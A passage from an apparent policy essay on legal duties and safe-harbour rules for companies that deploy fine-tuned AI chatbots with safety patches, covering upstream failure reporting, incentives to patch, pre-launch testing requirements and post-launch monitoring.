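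Deployers should also report failures upstream. After the accident, the benefits company was the only party that knew the adapter had failed on its fine-tune. Telling the research group, the fine-tuner and the base developer would take little time and could protect people using other services with the same adapter and fine-tune. The company shouldn't forward the user's conversation, which contains details about her health, but it could send a similar question that produces the same answer. SB 1000's deadlines of a few days seem reasonable for serious failures. Hugging Face or another hosting platform could pass on the reports when the parties don't know how to reach each other.

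### Would strict duties discourage patching?

Strict duties could discourage patching if they applied only to companies that patch. Suppose that an unpatched fine-tune costs a company $10,000 a year in expected injury claims, and that a patch would halve this. If the law makes only companies that patch spend $6,000 on tests and records, patching costs

$5,000 + $6,000 = $11,000,

so the company saves $1,000 by leaving the model unpatched. If every company that offers a fine-tuned model to the public has the same duty, the total is $16,000 without the patch and $11,000 with it. The duty to test should therefore come from offering the model to the public, so that a company can't avoid it by leaving out the patch.

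A safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from certain legal consequences if it meets specific conditions, could give companies a further reason to test. The scheme Williams and colleagues propose includes something similar, since a downstream developer could comply by showing that its changes don't materially affect the original model's safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe. But a base developer's safety case probably wouldn't mention late benefits or heart tablets, so the benefits company could satisfy this condition and still launch a dangerous chatbot.

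A deployer that adds a safety patch should be protected only if it tests the exact combination it plans to launch, with and without the patch. The test should include harmful requests, harmless ones and questions typical of the service. The deployer should choose the questions and the scoring method in advance, so that it can't try several AI judges and report the most flattering result. It should also keep the results and have people read a sample of the answers. It should lose its protection if it learns of a serious failure and does nothing.

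How much protection the deployer should get is harder to decide. Complete immunity would leave the injured user to pay for her own treatment. A fairer rule would protect the deployer from fines, and from being treated as the model's legal developer just because it added a patch. Courts could also presume that the deployer had taken reasonable care unless the user proved otherwise. She could still claim under strict liability, as in the EU's new product liability rules. But in an American negligence case she might lose because of the presumption, which is a serious drawback.

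A safe harbour should require monitoring after launch as well as testing, because a chatbot can pass a test and still give harmful answers. If it answers 300 questions about medicines without giving a harmful answer, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. As a rule of thumb, dividing 3 by the number of questions gives the upper limit with 95% confidence. If users ask ten such questions a day, a 1% failure rate would lead to one harmful answer every ten days on average.

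Having two people check all 300 answers would cost about $1,000 at the rates assumed earlier for human readers. A small company could reasonably ask for a cheaper test if its chatbot had few users or dealt only with trivial subjects, though the benefits company's subject isn't trivial.
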